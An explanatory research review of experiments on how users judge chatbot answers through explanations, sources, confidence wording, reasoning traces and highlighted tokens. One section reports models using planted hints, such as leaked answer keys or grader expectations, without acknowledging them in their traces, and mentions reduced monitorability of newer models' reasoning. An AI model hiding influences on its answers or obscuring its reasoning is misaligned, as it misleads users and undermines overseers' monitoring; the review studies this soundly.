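Most chatbots show no confidence score, so users judge an answer by its wording, its length and any sources it cites. In experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Plain statements of doubt and links to accurate sources did help people tell the difference. Respondents to a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated the chatbot answers they had seen as moderately accurate, and many thought it would be useful to know when the chatbot was unsure.

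### How much readers can tell from an explanation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities and had it write an explanation for each answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with these explanations and, without seeing the model's confidence, estimated the probability that each answer was right.

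The table gives expected calibration error, where lower is better, and AUC, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance. The last column comes from a second experiment.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
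| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers of ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the models' own confidence was a much better guide. On the exam questions, readers' calibration error was at least 1.9 times the models', mainly because they overestimated the models, but on the trivia questions it was only slightly larger. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject judged the answers no better than others did.

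The experiment may exaggerate readers' overconfidence. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment but on 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual performance would have been overconfident here. But this can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

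Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model that is unsure might still write a confident explanation. Companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes the explanation after it has chosen an answer, so it may simply produce text that fits the choice.

### Longer explanations and statements of doubt

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

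Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them judge the answers, since their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so an answer in which the model had high confidence could begin "I am not sure".

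Readers were much less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of accurate wording by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. With matched wording, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

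This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But the benefit did not depend on using the best cut-offs, since readers' AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the pairs of cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

The matched wording is in effect a three-level confidence score in words. The reasons that followed it were not always sound. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

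Participants in the exam experiments also answered each question themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income-prediction experiments, people who doubted the AI had no better alternative.

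Developers could also train a chatbot to state its confidence accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two models this way and improved both calibration and discrimination. But training a model to rate its confidence in single answers did not reliably improve its ability to compare its confidence in two answers, or vice versa.

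Tone may matter too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a warm conversational style indirectly increased people's agreement with a chatbot when it was wrong.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They defined an explanation as the facts and arguments a chatbot gives to support its answer, whether or not these reflect how the model produced it. They asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and gave them help from a fictional chatbot called Theta.

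Theta was right on four of the eight questions. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four forms: alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, and with both. Participants never learned which answers were right. The researchers produced Theta's explanations with ChatGPT-4o. For wrong answers, they asked it why the wrong answer was correct. They took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

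| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy | Projected accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

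When people saw only the answer, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and these effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit on those answers.

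The projection in the last column assumes that people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, explanations would improve accuracy more than sources would, but only because people would agree with the chatbot more often. People caught mistakes most often when they saw sources alone.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent and 73.2% when there was no explanation. Contradictory explanations were therefore no more persuasive than none. This comparison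 rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Why a source or a contradiction can reveal an error

A fluent explanation is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because a language model can write one for a wrong answer just as easily. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. When responses gave no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and those of wrong answers 5.51.

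Contradictions are a better guide, but they are uncommon. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and, as in Kim and colleagues' materials, a quarter of its wrong answers and none of its right answers contain a contradiction. A user who notices every contradiction can safely reject five answers but gets no warning about the other 15 errors. Of the 95 answers left, 80 are right, so an answer without a contradiction has an 84% chance of being right, only slightly above the original 80%.

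A source gives the user evidence that the model did not write, so an accurate source will conflict with a wrong answer. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked a source and corrected it.

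In the main experiment, people rejected 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened a source and 24.2% when they had sources but opened none. People chose whether to open a source, so part of this difference may exist because more careful people both open sources and think harder.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of adding reference links to AI search answers, using a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The links increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or not. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because Li and Aral measured how trustworthy people found the answers, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers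 with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source material with AI explanations. They asked 162 people to check 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model.

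| What participants could read | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% | 25.4 seconds |

The fourth column follows from the two before it, because people can be correct either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one:

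share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they reached it in very different ways. Those who read explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full article and 4.3 among those given the paragraphs.

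The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the same model to justify the answers, including the wrong ones. Participants in this group could not see the article, so they had little chance of discovering this.

### Explanations that cite clues in the question

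Users can also check an explanation that has no link if it refers to something already in front of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

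Gor and colleagues counted an explanation as grounded if it cited specific clues from the question as evidence, and had GPT-4o rate each explanation's grounding from 1 to 5. In one round, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team's wrong answer. Another AI gave the right answer with 80% confidence, and the players switched to it because that AI's explanation cited the text of the question.

The researchers tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that an AI's answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. Grounding was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Teams also tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features only weakly predicted a right answer.

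Gor and colleagues report that grounded explanations increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams abandoned wrong first answers more often. They do not give the counts behind it or say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If teams would otherwise have abandoned half of their wrong answers, a 12% relative increase would bring the share to 56%, and a 12-point increase would bring it to 62%. The figure also does not measure how often teams kept correct answers.

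The study was observational, so grounding may not have caused the extra switching. AI systems that cited clues well may also have been right more often or answered easier questions, and experienced players could have recognized correct answers without the citations.

The game also provides a small comparison of explanations with confidence scores. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted what players relied on when they revised an answer and the options conflicted. Going by the percentages in the paper, players relied on an explanation in about 30 decisions, of which 25 were right, and on confidence in about 11, of which 6 were right. The sample is small and excludes cases where no available answer was right. The scores were also poor guides because different people built the systems, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. One system gave 90% confidence to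 the answer "Willy Wonka" when the right answer was "Christ".

### Whether the results count against detail

The evidence is stronger against detail that users cannot check than against detail in general. Most readers had nothing to check the long explanations against in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, or the AI explanations in Irons and colleagues'. People who had a full article caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers, even though an article contains far more detail than either kind of explanation. Students in Cohen and colleagues' study could also check the helpful LSAT explanations against the question.

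This distinction is still an inference, because none of these experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation while keeping its length and content the same. In Irons and colleagues' study, the explanations usually endorsed the answer and the paragraphs did not, and this difference may have mattered more than whether people could check the text.

Detail that people can check does not guarantee calibrated trust either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a study of fact-checking, found that people who read retrieved passages were more confident than those who read AI explanations, even when their judgements were wrong. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in a chatbot's answer with evidence from scientific papers. The researchers trusted the chatbot less than they did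 with ordinary citations, but they did not edit its text more heavily.

Much of this evidence comes from older models. Steyvers and colleagues used models released between 2022 and 2024, Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, and the quiz systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results from newer models are mixed. Explanations from GPT-OSS 20B made errors harder to catch, while those from ChatGPT-5 helped Cohen and colleagues' students on LSAT questions. People's tendency to trust longer text probably depends little on which model wrote it. Contradictions might be a less useful warning in models that contradict themselves less often, since users would see fewer signs of the remaining errors. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues showed people reasoning traces, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) later tested.

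## Full reasoning traces, short summaries, and arguments for and against an answer

Reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer. A designer can show users the whole reasoning trace, a short summary of it, or a separate explanation that a model writes afterwards. In a small experiment from May 2026, people were somewhat better at judging answers with any of these than with the answer alone, and the full trace helped about as much as a list of arguments for and against the answer. But traces often leave out something that influenced the answer, and readers are unlikely to notice.

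### How the experiment worked

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that reveals its full trace. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

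The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer only
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by a second model
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which a third model argued that the answer was correct
- the answer and arguments for and against it, also by the third model

The summary is the closest to what most people see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of raw traces.

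Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
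| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

### The full trace did as well as arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted right answers 14.6 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was 21.0 points with the trace and 20.8 with the arguments, compared with 6.2 for the answer alone. False trust was also lower with every explanation than without one. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right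 answers by more.

The choice between the trace and the arguments depends partly on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, it was right half the time, and the two worked equally well. If it were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the arguments. Scores would be lower with the arguments because the arguments against an answer also make people less likely to accept right answers, which would be far more common. A designer might still prefer the arguments where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

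An example from the paper suggests why the arguments have this drawback. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument for its answer set out the calculation. The argument against it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which R1 had made. A model told to argue against a right answer still has to produce objections, so readers must work out whether each one describes a real error.

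Discussing alternative answers can work well when readers are able to weigh them. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations that covered every answer choice helped law-exam students correct the AI's errors, and their success differed significantly between the displays (p < 0.001). Showing evidence for a second answer was less successful in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

Palod and colleagues' experiment is too small to be conclusive. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The trace's effect on right answers is about twice its standard error, which is only borderline evidence because each person contributed four of those judgements and the study made many comparisons. The results tables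 contain no significance tests.

### How people reacted to a trace that seemed helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful, although a different model had written these afterwards. They found only 56.5% of the full traces helpful, the lowest share for any type of explanation.

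These impressions strongly affected their decisions. People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they had found helpful and 35.6% of the others. The paper's figures imply that the AI was right on about 55% of the first group and 44% of the second, so a helpful-looking trace was a weak sign that the answer was right, but people treated it as a strong one. A helpful-looking summary was an even weaker sign. People accepted 77.3% of the answers whose summary they had found helpful and 25.0% of the others, though the AI was right on about 52% of the first group and 47% of the second.

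Summarizing a reasoning trace may remove hesitations and clumsy steps that could have warned a reader. But the difference between traces and summaries could easily be due to chance, so this explanation needs a larger test.

### Whether the best display depends on what the user knows

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets.

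| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

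This pattern makes sense. People who know the answer only have to compare it with the AI's, so a long explanation adds little and may make them doubt themselves. People with some knowledge can weigh objections, which would explain why they did best with arguments for and against. People who can't solve the problem have only the explanation to rely on, and they did better with every kind of explanation than with none.

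The data are too limited to support such a detailed account. The paper does not give the size of these groups, and some may be tiny. For example, the 61.5% for people who knew the answer and saw both sides could be 8 judgements out of 13. In that case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 82%, which includes the 80.0% for people who saw the answer alone. In the middle column, the arguments lead the full trace by only 2.3 points. In the last column, the trace did better than the arguments on both measures.

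People who said they knew the answer also had to give it before they saw the AI's, while the others did not. Committing to an answer first may itself have made people rely less on the AI and its explanation.

The most consistent result is that explanations helped people who did not already know the answer. In the last two columns, all four explanations did better than the answer alone, on both accuracy and false trust. But every comparison uses the same small group of people who saw only the answer, and that group did slightly worse than a coin toss in both columns. If the group did badly by chance, every explanation would look better than it was. A designer could take this as a reason to show some explanation to people who cannot check an answer, but not to choose a different display for each level of expertise.

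### Finding mistakes in a trace

The layout of a trace may affect how easily people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the traces. With a plain step-by-step trace, people found 95.5% of the errors and reported errors in 7.7% of the traces that had none. When the model first stated a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the error-free traces. Still, more people preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%).

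Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, so the percentages are based on a few dozen judgements per format. The gap in false alarms is probably due to about three people. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could have found the error by comparing them. Ordinary users see only one trace and aren't asked to look for a mistake.

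Missing steps in an AI's reasoning are particularly hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable. The reasoning for each judgement was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
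|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 40% but had no detectable effect on their trust. People who agreed with the AI's verdict also trusted it more and reported fewer errors. This may be less of a problem in mathematics, where readers have less personal stake in the conclusion. But missing steps, the fault that readers are worst at noticing, were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six AI models produced without any tampering.

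### Whether a trace shows how the answer arose

A trace can contain sound arguments and still lack faithfulness, much as an appliance breakdown can match a home's total and assign the electricity to the wrong appliances. Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the trace acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

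1. The model answered a question without a hint.
2. Young asked again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the trace and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint.

faithfulness rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, whose traces participants read in Palod and colleagues' study. It also varied with the kind of hint, but was not consistently higher for larger models.

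| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave 97.3% for the professor hint. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude classified many of the traces as not presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Young notes that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, with the same types of hint, found rates of only 39% for DeepSeek R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement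 may explain the higher figure for R1 in the newer study.

People who read only the final answer learn much less about such influences. A rougher count based on keywords found references to the hint in 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A summary might also omit the reference, though Young did not test summaries.

Other research suggests that models are more likely to mention hints that take some work to use. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), when a hint simply gave an answer, models often used it without saying so, but they were more likely to mention a hint written as an equation.

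The newest commercial models may be harder to assess. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) of a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 was among the models best able to control the contents of their reasoning. These findings don't measure how often traces are faithful, but they are reasons not to assume that traces become more faithful as models improve.

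*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful when it fails to mention a hint. It might correctly describe the steps that led to an answer but leave out one influence on them, just as a person can give an honest but incomplete account of a decision. Such a trace is useful to someone checking the steps, but it could mislead someone who wants to know everything that affected the answer.

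How much this harms the reader depends on how the hint affects the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes two possibilities. The hint might push the model into illogical reasoning that it would otherwise have recognized as flawed, which a reader could catch by checking the argument. Or the hint might slightly bias many steps, none of which looks wrong by itself.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

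Readers may misunderstand a trace even if it omits nothing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) deleted one sentence at a time from traces for simple arithmetic problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 university graduates to answer 50 questions each, choosing which of four sentences a later one depended on.

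Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody got even half the questions right, and people who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man running 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence whose removal changed what the model wrote next was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally look for an earlier sentence giving the distance, and one of the options did, but the model could also get the distance from the problem itself.

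This test measures whether people can reconstruct how a model produced its text, not whether they can judge an argument's soundness. Deleting a filler sentence may change what the model writes next without affecting its final answer. The result is therefore evidence against reading a trace as a record of the model's computation, but not against using the trace to check a calculation.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at effects on the final answer instead. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its trace and counted how often it reached the same answer:

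importance of a step = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check its work. The first remark had no effect, but the second led it to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but still missed much of what the repeated runs had shown. The experiment didn't test whether people could pick out these steps, but Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect them to do better.

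### How an unfaithful trace can mislead a careful reader

Suppose a user is 60% sure of their answer to a question with four options and mentions that answer in the prompt. The AI, which is normally right 80% of the time, gives the same answer, and its trace contains only plausible arguments about the subject. The user has to decide how much the agreement should raise their confidence.

If the AI reached the answer independently, it is worth a lot. The AI would choose the user's answer 80% of the time if it were right, but only about 6.7% of the time if it were wrong, assuming that its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The user's confidence should therefore rise to

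(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.067) ≈ 95%

If the AI adopted the user's suggestion without checking it, it would have agreed whether or not the suggestion was right. Its agreement is therefore no evidence for the suggestion, and the user's confidence should stay at 60%.

A faithful trace would show the user which of these had happened. If the trace is unfaithful, the user may mistake an echo of their own view for a second opinion and become 95% sure of an answer that warrants only 60% confidence. Reading more carefully helps only if the arguments contain a mistake that the user can recognize. The user can avoid the problem by asking the question without suggesting an answer. Young did not test users' own guesses, but the professor hint was similar, and in 46% of the cases where it changed the answer, the trace included no acknowledgment that the model had relied on it.

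Faithfulness matters less when users can check the argument themselves, because a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. Users who cannot follow the proof have to treat the trace as evidence that the AI worked carefully, so they are the most easily misled if the trace does not reflect how the AI produced its answer.

### Explanations from a model's internal concepts

Researchers can also take an explanation from inside a model instead of asking the model to write one. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, such as "has wings", and then uses those scores to classify the image. The concepts it displays are therefore part of the calculation.

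In *Clarity* (2026), participants saw the concepts behind a classification, with supporting concepts in green and opposing ones in red, and judged whether the classification was correct. They trusted models more when the concepts formed a coherent explanation that matched their intuitions. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of trust, and if anything, participants trusted the more accurate models less. When the concepts were less coherent, participants could not reliably judge whether the model was right.

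An explanation taken from a model's internals does not guarantee calibrated trust, because people may still respond to how sensible it looks. The study used classifiers with a fixed list of concepts. Language models have far more internal features, many of them harder to name, so their users might respond differently.

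## Marking which words or claims in an answer are doubtful

A single confidence score for a long answer does not show which part might be wrong. A designer can instead mark individual words, phrases or claims as doubtful. In one experiment, marking code that other programmers had needed to change helped programmers, but marking words to which the AI model had assigned a low probability did not. Marks can also make people reject correct text.

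### One false claim among ten

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains ten claims, one of them false. The model gives each of the nine true claims a 97% chance of being right and the false one a 40% chance. A designer who wanted a single score for the answer could calculate it in at least two ways:

chance that every claim is right = 0.97⁹ × 0.40 ≈ 30%

average chance that a claim is right = (9 × 0.97 + 0.40) ÷ 10 ≈ 91%

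The first calculation assumes that errors in different claims are independent. Both results reasonably describe the same answer, but a user may discard it after seeing 30% or accept all of it after seeing 91%. Users may also misread the number. In interviews with eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

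Neither score helps the user find the false claim. A user who knew that exactly one was false and checked the claims in random order would need 5.5 checks on average to find it. With a score on each claim, the user could start with the one marked 40% and find the error on the first check.

Real marks would be less accurate. Suppose that, over many answers like this one, software marks 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It then marks an average of 0.8 false and 0.9 true claims per answer, so slightly more than half of the marked claims are true. If checking a claim always settles whether it is true, the averages per answer are as follows.

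| What the user does | True claims kept | False claims kept | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole answer | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects the whole answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes every marked claim | 8.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Checks every marked claim | 9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Checks all ten claims | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Checking only the marked claims removes 80% of the errors with 17% of the work of checking every claim. But users who assume that every marked claim is wrong discard almost one true claim per answer. Assuming that all unmarked text is correct means missing the error in one answer out of five.

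### Why an improbable word can be harmless

The easiest marks to produce use the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and selects one. The selected token's *generation probability* is therefore

p(token | all the tokens before it)

*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, treats low token probabilities as a sign that the model may be inventing something. An interface can highlight every token whose probability falls below a threshold.

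This number measures how predictable a word was, which is different from whether the claim is true. Suppose a model writes two sentences about a museum:

| Sentence | Probability of the chosen word | Main alternatives | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The opening drew a *large* crowd." | 35% | "big" (30%), "huge" (25%) | Yes |
| "The museum opened in *1937*." | 90% | "1938" (8%) | No, it opened in 1938 |

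A threshold of 50% would highlight the harmless word "large" but not the false date. The model was unsure how to word the first sentence, but not what to claim. Adding up the probabilities of the three words with nearly the same meaning gives 90%, which is a better measure of its confidence in the claim. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar methods, which generate several answers and group those that mean the same. These methods would still miss the false date, because the model is confident in it.

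Computer code has the same problem. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that many names are suitable when a model names a new variable, so each has a low probability. A programmer who sees the name highlighted may look for an error that isn't there.

### Highlights on code written by AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether a different kind of highlight would work better. They asked 30 programmers at a large American technology company to correct three short, faulty programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. One was supposed to convert a number to base 7. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a low probability of being generated, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably edit. They had up to ten minutes for each program.

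To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They set the threshold for generation probability at about 69%, so that both methods highlighted around 200 characters in total.

| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per program | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
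| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of it, since about 70% of attempts in the other two conditions ran out of time, compared with 44% with highlights on likely edits. Programmers also added significantly less code with those highlights than with none. The differences in tests passed and in how programmers ranked the tools could be due to chance. Programmers seem to have ranked the tools mainly by how good the AI's code was, which varied between tasks.

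Highlighting likely edits also influenced where programmers made changes. They edited or removed 65% of the highlighted tokens, compared with 46% of the same tokens without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens raised the share that programmers changed only from 23% to 26%. Programmers evidently acted on highlights mainly when they could see something worth changing.

This was a best case, because the highlights came from corrections to the same programs. For new code, software would have to predict the edits, perhaps by learning from records of programmers' past changes. Software trained that way would also learn to ignore errors that programmers usually overlook. The experiment is good evidence that accurate highlights can help, but it doesn't show that software can produce them.

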